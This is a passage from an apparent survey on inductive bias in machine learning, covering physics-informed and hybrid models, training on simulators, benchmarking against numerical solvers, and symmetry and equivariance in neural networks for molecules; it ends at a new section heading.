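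They prove that no predictor can beat M^q by much unless its program contains information about the data that is missing from q. A predictor's loss, in bits, is the sum of log₂(1/p) over its predictions, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. If another predictor's total loss is 50 bits lower than that of M^q, its program must contain at least 50 bits of such information, up to a constant that depends only on the computer.

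This is a reason to prefer the line modulo 19. A short program can settle on f(x) = x after the first example, f(4) = 4. Ebtekar and colleagues see no accessible way to pick out the cubic before seeing all three examples, because a program that did so would already have to contain equivalent information. This reason depends on what is in the store, so it would not apply to a learner whose store included the cubic.

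The theorem guarantees only that no realistic alternative will predict much better than M^q, which may itself predict poorly. It also allows unlimited computing time, so it describes an ideal rather than a usable method. Specific knowledge is still needed. Everything a researcher knows about papayas belongs in q, and a learner without that knowledge could do much worse.

### Does simplicity explain good predictions?

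Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the name "Occam's razor" obscures a shift from one kind of simplicity to another. Classical learning theory links good generalisation to the capacity of a whole class of functions. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the single function that training returns, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this property to generalisation in a comparable way. The first kind of simplicity does not require the second, since a small class of only complicated functions has the same generalisation guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones.

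Wilson's bound applies to individual functions. It shows that a network which fits its training set and compresses well will probably have a low error on new examples from the same distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue, rightly it seems, that bounds of this kind depend on the prior, and are tight only when the functions that fit the data are compressible under it. The bound does not explain why a network that compresses well can fit photographs with their real labels but not with random ones.

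One could answer that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues find this hard to believe as a general claim, and the success of machine learning cannot support the claim if the claim is meant to explain that success. Another answer is that people make datasets simple by how they select, sort and label the data. This is less plausible for text from the internet, which developers use largely as they find it.

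A more modest approach is to look for the right preference in each domain. In 2025 Batterman and Woodward argued that photographs have statistical regularities, such as correlations that follow power laws, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. The results of Teney and colleagues fit this approach, since ReLU was close to the best choice for classifying images but not for many tabular datasets. A researcher who relies on simplicity to classify photographs is making an assumption about photographs, and needs separate evidence to make the same assumption about electricity prices.

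## How does a physical model narrow the set of candidate functions?

In the physical sciences, researchers often know an equation that the target function has to satisfy, and an equation can exclude far more candidates than a preference for simplicity. Suppose a drug leaves the body at a rate proportional to the amount u still there:

u′ = −ku

Here u′ is the rate of change of u, and k is a positive constant. Every solution has the form u(t) = Ae^(−kt), where A is the amount at time zero. If a doctor knows k is 0.231 per hour and measures 80 milligrams two hours after the dose, she can calculate the amount at any other time. For example, it is 40 milligrams at five hours and 20 at eight. If the doctor doesn't know k, she needs a second measurement, such as 40 milligrams at five hours, which gives k = ln(80/40)/3 = 0.231.

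Without the law, no finite number of measurements determines the function. As with the three points on a line, the doctor could always add a multiple of a product such as (t − 2)(t − 5), which is zero at the measured times, and get another function that fits the same measurements.

For an equation like this, the learner usually needs at least one measurement for each unknown coefficient and starting value. Even that many may not be enough if they are badly timed. The frictionless oscillator x″ = −x has the solutions A cos t + B sin t, and measurements at t = 0 and t = π give A and −A, which do not determine B. Readings taken close together also make the problem ill-conditioned. If the doctor's second reading comes six minutes after the first and is 1 percent too high, the estimate of k falls from 0.231 to 0.131.

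### Fitting the parameters of a known equation

The most direct way to use a law is to make its solutions the hypothesis class. The learner chooses the parameters p that minimise

Σ (u(tᵢ; p) − yᵢ)²

where u(t; p) is the solution with parameters p and yᵢ is the measurement at time tᵢ. For the drug, p consists of A and k.

Even with a correct law and plenty of measurements, the answer can remain open. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a standard model of an epidemic in a population of N people, of whom S can still catch the disease, I are infectious and R have recovered:

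dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

The parameter β is the transmission rate, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. At the start, almost everyone can catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation for I becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and we can estimate only that difference from early case counts.

For example, a transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. In both cases infections double about every three and a half days. But they stop growing when the susceptible share S/N has fallen to 1/(βD), which is 33 percent for the first pair and 71 percent for the second. Dividing the equation for I by the one for S and integrating gives the share of the population that is infectious at the peak:

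1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD)

| β | D | Early growth per day | βD | Infectious at the peak | Infected by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.2 | 3 | 30% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 2 days | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.5% | 51% |

The two curves separate slowly. By the time 5 percent of the population has caught the disease, the growth rates are 0.185 and 0.165 per day, a difference that noisy case counts could easily hide.

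D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from these equations, so the law was exactly right. When they fitted β and D by gradient descent, the forecast still depended on the starting value of D, much as it did for the equation with two unknown weights. Real forecasters get information about D from studies of how the virus behaves in patients, and about β from data on contacts between people. If patients stay infectious for about ten days, a hospital should prepare for the larger peak. A count of recoveries would also help determine D, because daily recoveries divided by current infections equal 1/D.

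Cosmologists face the same difficulty. Grosso and colleagues point out that some combinations of cosmological parameters produce nearly identical observations, so cosmologists need other kinds of measurement or strong prior assumptions to tell them apart.

### Penalising violations of the equation

Most equations in physics have no solution that anyone can write as a formula. A physics-informed neural network represents the unknown solution by a network, û, and adds a penalty wherever û violates the equation. The convection equation, which describes a shape carried along at speed c, is a common test case:

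∂u/∂t + c ∂u/∂x = 0

The two derivatives are the rates of change of u in time and in space. If the shape starts as sin x on a loop of length 2π, the exact solution is sin(x − ct). The network's loss is the sum of four terms, sometimes each weighted.

| Term | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Data | (1/n) Σ (û(xᵢ, tᵢ) − yᵢ)² | Misses at the n measurements |
| Equation | (1/m) Σ (∂û/∂t + c ∂û/∂x)² | Violations of the equation at m chosen points |
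| Start | (1/a) Σ (û(xᵢ, 0) − sin xᵢ)² | A wrong shape at time zero |
| Boundary | (1/b) Σ (û(0, tᵢ) − û(2π, tᵢ))² | A gap where the ends of the loop meet |

The equation term corresponds to the penalty λR(f) in ordinary regularisation, where R(f) measures how badly a function violates the equation. In this example, only one function exactly satisfies the equation, the starting shape and the boundary condition, so researchers often drop the data term and use the network only to solve the equation. If they have measurements but do not know a coefficient such as c, they can keep the data term and fit the coefficient along with the weights.

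Training a physics-informed neural network often goes wrong. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, found that the error on the convection equation reached almost 100 percent once c was above 10. The network was large enough to represent the solution, so they blamed the optimisation. The equation term made the loss a rugged function of the network's parameters, and giving that term less weight made training easier but produced solutions that broke the law. Starting with a small c and raising it gradually, or training on one short stretch of time after another, reduced the error by a factor of up to 10 to 100.

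Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, found that overfitting is another cause of failure. With c = 50, a standard network returned zero almost everywhere, yet its training loss was low. In the problem regions, the network violated the equation only slightly at the chosen points but by a large amount between them.

In the drug example, suppose a curve starts at 80 milligrams, drops to zero before the first point where the computer checks the equation, and stays there. It satisfies u′ = −ku at every check, because zero is a solution. Enforcing a law at finitely many points, like fitting a finite training set, therefore leaves many possible functions.

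Andersen and Matsubara therefore evaluated the loss at 10,000 random points held out from training. In the failed runs, the training loss fell while the loss at these points stayed high. Earlier researchers had blamed such failures on rounding errors and reported success with more precise arithmetic, but they had also used a grid of 10,201 points. With only 144 points, training on the equation for a vibrating string failed even with the more precise arithmetic.

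Regularisation fixed the failures. Even an ordinary penalty on the squares of the weights was enough for the convection equation. A better penalty limits how quickly the violation of the equation changes from place to place, so that the network cannot satisfy the equation at one point and violate it right beside it. The table compares an earlier method, which used precise arithmetic alone, with precise arithmetic plus this penalty. Errors are relative to the size of the true solution.

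| Equation | Points, earlier method | Error | Points, with the penalty | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | 10,403 | 0.72% | 800 | 0.0005% |
| Reaction | 10,403 | 5.0% | 456 | 0.003% |
| Wave | 10,504 | 0.81% | 444 | 0.04% |
| Allen–Cahn | 10,504 | 5.5% | 4,396 | 0.04% |

Overfitting does not explain every failure. On the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how two phases of a material separate, the training and test losses both stayed high for the network that used less precise arithmetic. This suggests that the network was hard to optimise, and more precise arithmetic largely solved the problem. The four equations are also simple and have known solutions, so these results do not show how well the penalty works on problems such as turbulent flow.

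### Letting a network learn what the equation leaves out

Researchers often know only part of the law. A hybrid model solves the part they know and uses a network for the rest:

du/dt = F(u) + g(u)

Here F is the known physics and g is the network. For the drug, F(u) could be −ku, and g could describe whatever else affects the amount in the body.

Weather and climate models suit this approach. They solve the equations of air motion on a grid, but the solution misses clouds and storms smaller than a grid cell, so modellers add approximate formulas for their effects. NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from Google, replaces these formulas with a network. Its grid cells span 2.8 degrees, or about 300 kilometres at the equator. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (2025) describes how the network learns the difference between the solver's output and ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, over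 forecasts of six hours to five days. The program can calculate how a forecast error depends on each weight in the network, even through many steps of the solver, so the network can learn while the whole model runs. Many other hybrids drift or become unstable.

In *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2024) trained a version of NeuralGCM on satellite measurements of rainfall. One network predicts the rain, and the model then calculates evaporation from the water budget, so that water does not appear or vanish. Over 2002–2014, its average error in mean rainfall was 0.45 millimetres a day, 40 percent lower than the 0.74 for 37 runs of conventional climate models. The model still underestimated the heaviest rain, and on variables other than rain it did worse than the leading physics-based forecast,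 which uses a much finer grid.

The physical part should help most on shifted data, where the network has no examples. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the hybrid model NeuralGCM by warming the whole sea surface by up to 4 degrees. In most regions, sea surface temperature rarely varies by more than 2 degrees from year to year. NeuralGCM's changes in global temperature and rainfall resembled those of conventional models, but its upper-atmosphere warming and stratospheric winds did not. It also made storms outside the tropics too large, even without the extra warming. Nobody has observed a world with seas 4 degrees warmer, so the test measures agreement with other models, which could share the same errors.

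Adding a learned part to an existing model can require changes to its other parts. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that learned formulas improved ICON-A, a German atmosphere model, provided that researchers also recalibrated the existing formulas. This was probably necessary because modellers had tuned the old formulas to offset one another's errors.

*NeuralOGCM* (2025), an ocean model, goes further and learns some of its physical parameters together with a correcting network. Different combinations of parameters and network can then fit the data equally well. In the drug example, k = 0.2 with g(u) = 0 gives exactly the same curves as k = 0.1 with g(u) = −0.1u. Good forecasts from such a model are therefore not evidence that its physical parameters are right, unless something else limits what the network can learn.

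Some weather models use no explicit equations, yet they can outperform a physics-based system even on record-breaking weather, which lies outside their training data but still obeys the laws of physics. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that AI models that forecast a range of outcomes beat the leading physics-based system on record-breaking heat in every region and at every lead time they considered. *Beyond the record* (2026) found the same for most other variables and lead times.

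Earlier studies had found the physics-based models better at predicting extremes, but they compared single forecasts. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) explains that an AI model trained to give one forecast predicts something close to the average outcome, so it rarely predicts a record. A physics-based model predicts records more often and scores better if only the records that occurred are counted. The AI models tend to score better if false alarms are penalised more than misses.

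For weather forecasts, decades of global data can make up for the missing equations. But many of these networks still depend on physics indirectly, because they are trained on ERA5, which combines observations with a physics-based forecasting model. Whether the networks have learned the physical laws is a separate question.

### Training on simulated data

A researcher can also use a law to produce examples. A simulator s solves the equations for many inputs xⱼ, and a network h learns from the results by minimising

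(1/M) Σ ℓ(h(xⱼ), s(xⱼ))

over M simulated examples. The simulated examples can also serve as pretraining before a smaller number of real ones.

For instance, the doctor could simulate thousands of patients with different values of A and k, and train a network to predict the amount of the drug at eight hours from the readings at two and five. Since the three times are evenly spaced, every simulated patient follows the rule u(8) = u(5)²/u(2), which gives 40²/80 = 20 milligrams for the patient above. If the simulator instead removed the drug at a constant rate, roughly as the body removes alcohol, the rule would be u(8) = 2u(5) − u(2), which gives zero. Each network would pass a held-out test on patients from its own simulator, so the doctor would need real readings at eight hours to tell which simulator was right.

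Particle physicists depend heavily on simulation because they cannot directly calculate how likely a detector reading is under a theory. According to Grosso and colleagues, a full simulation of one collision in a detector takes 1 to 10 seconds, and an analysis may need as many as ten billion collisions, which would take a single processor more than 300 years. Networks trained on such simulations can generate similar data 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

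A classifier may learn to exploit flaws in the simulation, and then do well on simulated collisions but fail on real ones in ways that are hard to predict. Errors can also accumulate if a biased fast simulator supplies the training data for another network. Physicists try to limit these problems by varying the detector settings and theoretical assumptions within their uncertainties, and by calibrating the results on real data. Simulation can make the consequences of a theory much easier for a network to learn, though it adds no new evidence about nature.

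Climate modellers have met the same problem. Many earlier hybrid models learned small-scale processes from very detailed simulations and, as Yuval and colleagues note, inherited those simulations' biases. This was one reason to train on satellite measurements instead.

### Comparisons with standard solvers

When the equation, its coefficients and the starting conditions are all known, they usually determine the solution, and standard numerical methods can calculate it. A network's only possible advantage is then to calculate it with less computation. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined how reliable published claims of this advantage are for equations related to fluids. They left out physics-informed networks because earlier work had shown these to be far slower than standard methods at such problems.

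McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles, 76 of which claimed to beat a standard method. They checked whether each comparison was made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the standard method was efficient for that equation. Sixty of the 76 articles failed at least one of these checks. A common mistake was to time the network against the very accurate solver that had produced its training data, although the same solver can run much faster at the network's lower accuracy. When they repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods, the standard method did better in seven.

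Later work has added the cost of preparing the network. Let B be the cost of generating its training data and training it, q the cost of one prediction, and C the cost of one solution from a standard solver of the same accuracy. *Breakeven complexity* (2026) uses the number of solutions at which the two methods cost the same, which is

N = B/(C − q)

If each training example takes at least as much computation as one standard solution, N is larger than the number of training examples, however fast the network is. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, measured N for fluid seeping through a porous material. A network trained on 1,000 solutions had to replace about 30,000 standard solutions on a 64 × 64 grid, and about 900,000 on a 512 × 512 grid, to make up for the computation used to create it. The finer grid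 made the network slower but no more accurate, so a coarse, fast standard solution could still match its accuracy. They also recalculated the speedup for the main application in the original paper on the Fourier neural operator, a popular network of this kind. The network predicted solutions 440 times faster than the standard solver computed them, but the whole job was only about 1.5 times faster.

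Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, compared networks with standard solvers without counting this preparation, which favours the networks. On three problems, including the air pressure on the surface of a vehicle, the networks were faster at low to moderate accuracy, and the standard solvers did better at high accuracy. A network is therefore a reasonable choice for screening many thousands of rough designs, but a poor one for a single precise answer.

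Simple statistical methods can also be neglected competitors. MIT's *Simpler models can outperform deep learning at climate prediction* reports that linear pattern scaling, a traditional technique, predicted nearly every quantity better than a deep-learning model did. The researchers had not expected this for rainfall, which does not follow a linear pattern, and they then examined how natural variability in the climate simulations affected the benchmark.

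### When the law is wrong or incomplete

A physics-informed network can solve the wrong equation accurately. In *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) trained networks with deliberately wrong coefficients. In one setting of a problem about fluid flow in a box with a sliding lid, halving the viscosity changed the computed flow by 71 percent, yet the average training loss was 0.0071, lower than the 0.0088 obtained with the correct value. The loss measures violations of whichever equation the researcher supplied, so it cannot show that the coefficient is wrong. McShannon and Dietrich also tried six other checks, such as comparing several networks with one another, and none worked reliably.

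They had more success by going back to the trained network and asking which coefficient its output fits best. For the drug equation, the value of k that minimises the total violation Σ(u′ + ku)² is

k = −Σu′u / Σu²

where u and u′ come from the network at many points in time. If the doctor meant to use 0.231 but typed 0.321, this formula gives about 0.321. McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, tested the general version on an equation for a simple viscous flow. It flagged every network whose coefficient was off by 2 percent or more, and only 3 of 300 correct ones. The check is less dependable when the network satisfies its own equation poorly. It also missed errors of up to 2 percent in another problem, where the wrong value was built into the network's design as well as the equation.

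This check finds typing errors and outdated settings, but it compares the network only with what the researcher intended. If 0.231 is the wrong value for this patient, a network trained with 0.231 still passes. Detecting that error requires measurements from the patient.

The form of the law can be wrong as well. The enzymes that break down many drugs can work only so fast, so a more accurate equation is

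u′ = −Vu/(K + u)

where V is the fastest possible rate and K is the amount at which elimination runs at half that rate. When u is much smaller than K, this is almost the same as u′ = −ku with k = V/K. Let K be 1,000 milligrams and V be 231 milligrams per hour. An amount of 80 milligrams then falls to about 42 in three hours, close to the 40 that exponential decay predicts. After an overdose that leaves 5,000 milligrams in the body, about 4,430 remain three hours later, while exponential decay predicts 2,500. A held-out test on patients with ordinary doses would give little warning of this.

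In *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification*, Ma, Boullé and colleagues (2026) add a learned correction to a faulty law, much as a hybrid model does. One network predicts the solution, and a second learns from measurements what to add to the equation. This substantially reduced the errors caused by the faulty law in four test problems, including flow in a box and the stretching of a rubber-like material. In the drug example, the correction would have to equal the difference between −ku and the true rate. Measurements after ordinary doses determine that difference only for small amounts, so the correction at 5,000 milligrams would again depend on the network's inductive bias.

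## How many training examples is a known symmetry worth?

Even without a usable equation, a researcher may know that certain changes to the input leave the output unchanged. Chemists, for example, train networks to predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms, because calculating the energy from quantum mechanics is slow. They know before seeing any data that rotating a molecule does not change its energy.

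The same networks usually predict the force on each atom. If a force pulls an atom to the right and we give the whole molecule a quarter turn anticlockwise, the force on that atom now points upwards and is just as strong. The energy is invariant under rotation, while the forces are equivariant, which means that they rotate with the molecule. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, give the general definitions. If gx is the input x after a transformation g, then f is

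- invariant if f(gx) = f(x)
- equivariant if f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x)

where ρ(g) is the matching transformation of the output. For forces, ρ(g) is the same rotation applied to each arrow. The condition must hold for every g in a symmetry group, a set of transformations that contains the reverse of each member and the combined effect of any two. The four quarter turns of a square form a group of size four, and the rotations of a molecule form an infinite one.

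### Counting what a symmetry removes

Suppose there are 1,024 possible inputs, and a symmetry groups them into 256 sets of four equivalent inputs. There are 2^1024 yes-or-no functions on these inputs. An invariant function gives the same output for all four inputs in a set, so only 2^256 functions remain, and each example fixes the output at four inputs. By the earlier bound for finite classes, about 1,800 examples are enough instead of 7,130, a reduction by a factor of almost four.

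If a set contains no training example, the remaining functions still divide equally between yes and no on it. A symmetry extends each example's label to the rest of its set, but the learner needs some other assumption to generalize from one set to another. The number of examples saved also depends on which functions the hypothesis class already excludes. If the class contains only functions of the distances between atoms, they are all invariant under rotation already, so imposing that symmetry rules out no more functions.

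In general, a symmetry group of size |G| should reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of |G|. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, prove a result of this form for a method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, provided the target is exactly invariant. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that, for methods of this kind, the saving can reach the full factor of |G| only as the training set grows. Neither result covers an ordinary neural network trained by gradient descent.

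Tahmasebi and Jegelka show that invariance under an infinite group, such as the group of rotations, lowers the number of dimensions the learner has to cover. For example, a function on a flat disc that is invariant under rotation depends only on the distance from the centre, so the learner has to cover one dimension instead of two. Sampling a square at intervals of a tenth of its side takes about 100 points, while sampling a line of the same length takes 10. At intervals of a hundredth, the numbers are 10,000 and 100. The saving is finite, but it grows with the accuracy required.

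### Three ways to impose a symmetry

The first is to build it into the network. For a finite group, one can take any network f and average its outputs over all the transformed inputs:

F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx)

Transforming x first only reorders the terms, so F is exactly invariant whatever the weights are. Networks for molecules often use distances and angles instead, or have layers that pass on vectors that rotate with the input.

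An exactly equivariant network has the same error on a rotated input as on the original, because the prediction and the truth rotate together and the distance between them stays the same. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, tested this on models that predict how a scene changes, training them on a limited range of orientations. The equivariant network's error was the same at orientations it had never seen. An unconstrained network several times larger had errors there about 13 times as high in two dimensions and 17 times as high in three. But the equivariant network's fit in three dimensions was mediocre at every orientation, with an error 43 percent as large as that from predicting no change.

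The second way is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples. A rotated molecule keeps its energy label, and its force labels rotate with it. This works with any network, but it multiplies the training data, and the network learns the symmetry only approximately. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) notes that with random copies the remaining error falls only as one over the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many copies.

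Some symmetries need far more copies than others. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) assume that the energy can change noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström, a small fraction of a bond length. An atom 4 ångströms from the centre then has about 4π × 4²/0.1², or 20,000, distinguishable positions as the molecule rotates. The full number of orientations is larger, because this estimate ignores rotations about the line from the centre to that atom. A mirror image needs only one extra copy. The energy also should not depend on the order in which a program lists the atoms, and 30 atoms can be listed in 30! orders, about 2.7 × 10³².

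The third way is to penalise violations of the symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, added a second term to the loss, the average error on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule, compared with correctly rotated labels. This made the network slightly better at using extra data, but each training step took six times as much computation. By their estimate of the effect, its error was nearly 30 percent higher than the plain network's for the same total computation. They also tried another penalty, but training with it was unstable. The first penalty is close to augmentation, and each molecule appeared only once in training. When they instead repeated a small sample of the molecules 100 times, the plain network overfitted, and adding rotated copies prevented this.

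### Adly's measurement

Researchers often cite the predicted saving but have rarely measured how it changes with the size of the group. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) designed a task with an adjustable group size n. The inputs are points in a flat ring, and the label of a point at angle θ is 1 if cos(nθ) > 0 and 0 otherwise. The points labeled 1 form n evenly spaced petals, so rotating the pattern by 360/n degrees leaves it unchanged. Five percent of the labels are random errors.

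Adly compared five families of models, all built on the same small network with 1,185 weights:

- The correct-symmetry model averages its output over the n rotations that preserve the pattern.
- The wrong-symmetry model also averages over n rotations, but each step is only 0.7 times the correct angle.
- The augmented model sees all n correct rotations in training but only a single input when tested.
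- The plain model has no symmetry.
- The penalised model is the plain one with a penalty on the squares of its weights, to check whether any constraint of similar strength would help.

Adly trained each model on sets of 50 to 6,400 examples, doubling the size each time, and recorded the smallest size at which at least three of five random seeds reached 80 percent accuracy. Every model needed 50 examples with one petal and 200 with two. The table gives the results for three or more petals. A dash means that no size tried was enough.

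| Petals | Plain | Penalised | Wrong symmetry | Correct symmetry | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 800 | 50 | – |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 50 | – |
| 6 | 800 | 800 | 3,200 | 100 | – |
| 8 | 1,600 | – | 6,400 | 200 | – |
| 12 | 6,400 | – | – | 400 | – |

More petals make the task harder for every model, so the prediction is about the ratio of the training examples the plain model needs to those the correct-symmetry model needs. This ratio should equal n. Adly defines the exchange rate as the slope of the ratio's logarithm against the logarithm of n, so the predicted rate is 1. The estimated rate was 1.28, which means the ratio grew by a factor of about 2.4 each time n doubled. The ratio was 1 with three petals and 16 with 12. The rate stayed between 1.12 and 1.28 when Adly corrupted up to 30 percent of the training labels. For the penalised model the rate was −0.04, so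 a general constraint on the weights did not produce the saving.

The 1.28 estimate is uncertain. Resampling the seven group sizes gives a 95 percent interval of 0.92 to 2.05, but this ignores the variation between random seeds. A stricter analysis of a smaller replication resampled the seeds as well and gave an interval of −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero. The replication's average estimate was 0.54, so its interval does not directly describe the uncertainty in the 1.28. In the replication, the correct symmetry only halved the number of examples needed with 12 petals, from 3,200 to 1,600. The rate also depended on the target accuracy, falling from 0.96 at 70 percent to 0.14 at 85 percent. A third run with more closely spaced training sizes gave −0.82, with an interval too wide to be conclusive. Adly chose to analyse the ratio only after seeing the first results, and calls the study exploratory.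 The study supports a saving of roughly the predicted kind on this task, but not a precise rate.

The firmest result is that a wrong symmetry is worse than none. With three to eight petals, the wrong-symmetry model needed between 4 and 16 times as many examples as the plain one, and with 12 it never reached the target. The reason is easy to see in the last case. The pattern repeats every 30 degrees, but the wrong model averages over steps of 21 degrees, and two points 21 degrees apart have different labels 60 percent of the time. (The steps do not add up to a full turn, so the averaging imposes the false symmetry only approximately.)

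As statistical support, Adly cites an interval of 0.79 to 3.26, which excludes zero, but that interval compares the wrong symmetry with the correct one. The interval comparing the wrong symmetry with no symmetry is −1.93 to 1.48, which includes zero. Both intervals describe how the handicap changes with the number of petals, so the counts in the table are better evidence that the handicap exists.

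A held-out test would expose this mistake, because the wrong model does badly on points like those in its training set. But such a test can miss other false symmetries. In an external electric field, a molecule's energy can depend on its orientation. If a dataset contained each molecule in only one orientation, a rotation-invariant network could fit it perfectly and pass a held-out test, but still predict the wrong energy when a molecule was rotated.

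The augmented model's failure is weaker evidence against ordinary augmentation than it looks. In training, Adly averaged the model's outputs over the n rotations before calculating the loss, which removed ordinary augmentation's requirement that the output for each rotation be right. When Adly also averaged the outputs at test time, the augmented model matched the correct-symmetry model exactly, because the two were then doing the same calculation.

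The model with the correct symmetry needed 1/n as many examples, but it runs its network n times on each input, so the total computation was about the same.

### Does scale make such knowledge unnecessary?

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that improve with more computation tend to outperform systems with built-in knowledge in the long run. On this view, a chemist should skip the special architecture and train a bigger network on more molecules.

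Whether that works depends on how fast the errors fall. For many networks, the error follows a power law, C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation used in training. If two designs have the same exponent γ, the better one stays ahead by a constant factor, but if the exponents differ, that factor eventually grows without limit.

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison, found that equivariance reduced error by a constant factor. It compared two transformers, the standard design for language models, trained to predict how solid objects move and collide. One was ordinary and the other was equivariant under rotations, reflections and shifts. The equivariant version had about half the error at every amount of computation tested, across a thousandfold range, and the exponents relating error to computation were too close to tell apart.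 At the ordinary transformer's exponent of 0.268, halving its error takes about 13 times as much computation. This advantage assumes that both designs use the hardware equally well, but in practice two models with the same nominal computation could differ tenfold in training time, which might cancel most of it. With little data, the ordinary transformer did much worse, but augmentation closed the gap when training repeated the examples thousands of times.

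Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found different exponents. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecules in a single pass through the data. The table gives the exponents for data and for computation, and how much data or computation must increase to halve the error if the power law holds.

| Network | Geometry it works with | Data exponent | Data to halve the error | Computation exponent | Computation to halve the error |
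|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Raw positions, no rotational symmetry | 0.31 | 9.4 times | 0.142 | 130 times |
| EGNN | Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.39 | 5.9 times | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 4 times | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed rotating quantities | 0.75 | 2.5 times | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave a network to learn symmetry from the data, especially at large scale. But the last three networks all have rotational symmetry built in, and their exponents still differ widely, so much of the improvement must come from something else, probably from how much detail about the arrangement of atoms each network can represent. The theory of reduced dimensions does not explain the results either. As they point out, a molecule with n atoms has about 3n coordinates,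 and rotations account for only three of them.

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) reported results closer to Sutton's view in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*. They trained a transformer with a billion weights and no built-in rotational symmetry on four million molecules. Its accuracy was competitive with that of an eSEN network with six million weights, trained on the same data with the same amount of computation, and it ran faster. To test for equivariance, they compared the forces it predicted for a rotated molecule with the forces it predicted for the original, rotated the same way. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0.99 means about 8 degrees apart, so the match was close but not exact.

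They also gave the atoms an artificial order, which the network should ignore. Shuffling the order changed the predicted energy by less than 5 percent of the network's ordinary error. The counting estimate implies that learning this from examples would take 30! copies, far too many to train on. The network evidently did not have to see every order, presumably because a transformer can ignore the order labels. Such counts are therefore a poor guide to what a particular design can learn.

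These findings can all be true. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic plain network because transformers trained unstably in their experiments, whereas Kreiman and colleagues used a large transformer and a separate pretraining stage. A comparison at one budget cannot show which error falls faster, since two curves with different slopes can be close together at one point. Even the plain networks in all the studies' main comparisons had some built-in symmetry, because they treated the atoms or objects as an unordered set. The dispute is therefore mostly about rotations, which are easier to learn than permutations.

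More recent work strengthens the case for learning rotational symmetry instead of building it in. Bigi and colleagues trained a network with 730 million weights and no built-in rotational symmetry on large collections of materials. On a benchmark for finding stable materials it scored 0.924, against 0.925 for the best equivariant network, and it was better at predicting heat-related vibrations. A smaller version trained on ordinary molecules had lower energy errors than the equivariant networks it was compared with in all seven categories, though its force errors were higher in two. The unconstrained networks needed more passes through the data, but each pass took less computation. The materials scores used predictions averaged over a set of rotations, but the averaging noticeably affected only one of the measures.

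Remaining asymmetry usually adds little to the total error. Domina and colleagues rotated the input to a similar network and found that its predictions typically varied by 10 percent of the total error for energies and 31 percent for forces predicted directly. The error from asymmetry and the rest of the error add as squares, so making the network perfectly symmetric would still leave √(1 − 0.31²), or about 95 percent, of the force error.

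A small asymmetry can still matter in a long simulation, where the same error recurs at every step. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 pretrained networks, all with high reported accuracy. Those with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98 out of 1 for it, and most scored 1.000. The networks that had to learn it, including the family that Bigi and colleagues use, scored close to zero. The scale is very strict, so a deviation of 0.001 scores 0.37 and one of 0.01 scores almost nothing. Some networks without built-in mirror symmetry had learned it almost perfectly and others had not, and the size of the training set did not explain the difference.

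One crystal form of titanium is unstable at low temperature, but it is so symmetrical that the forces on its atoms cancel. A program that uses an equivariant network to search for a stable arrangement therefore leaves the atoms where they started. In calculations by Bigi and colleagues, the slight asymmetry of their network was enough to move the crystal into a more stable form. They suggest that this may be an advantage, but a researcher who wants to study the original form has to impose its symmetry separately.

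## How does experience with similar problems supply the missing assumption?

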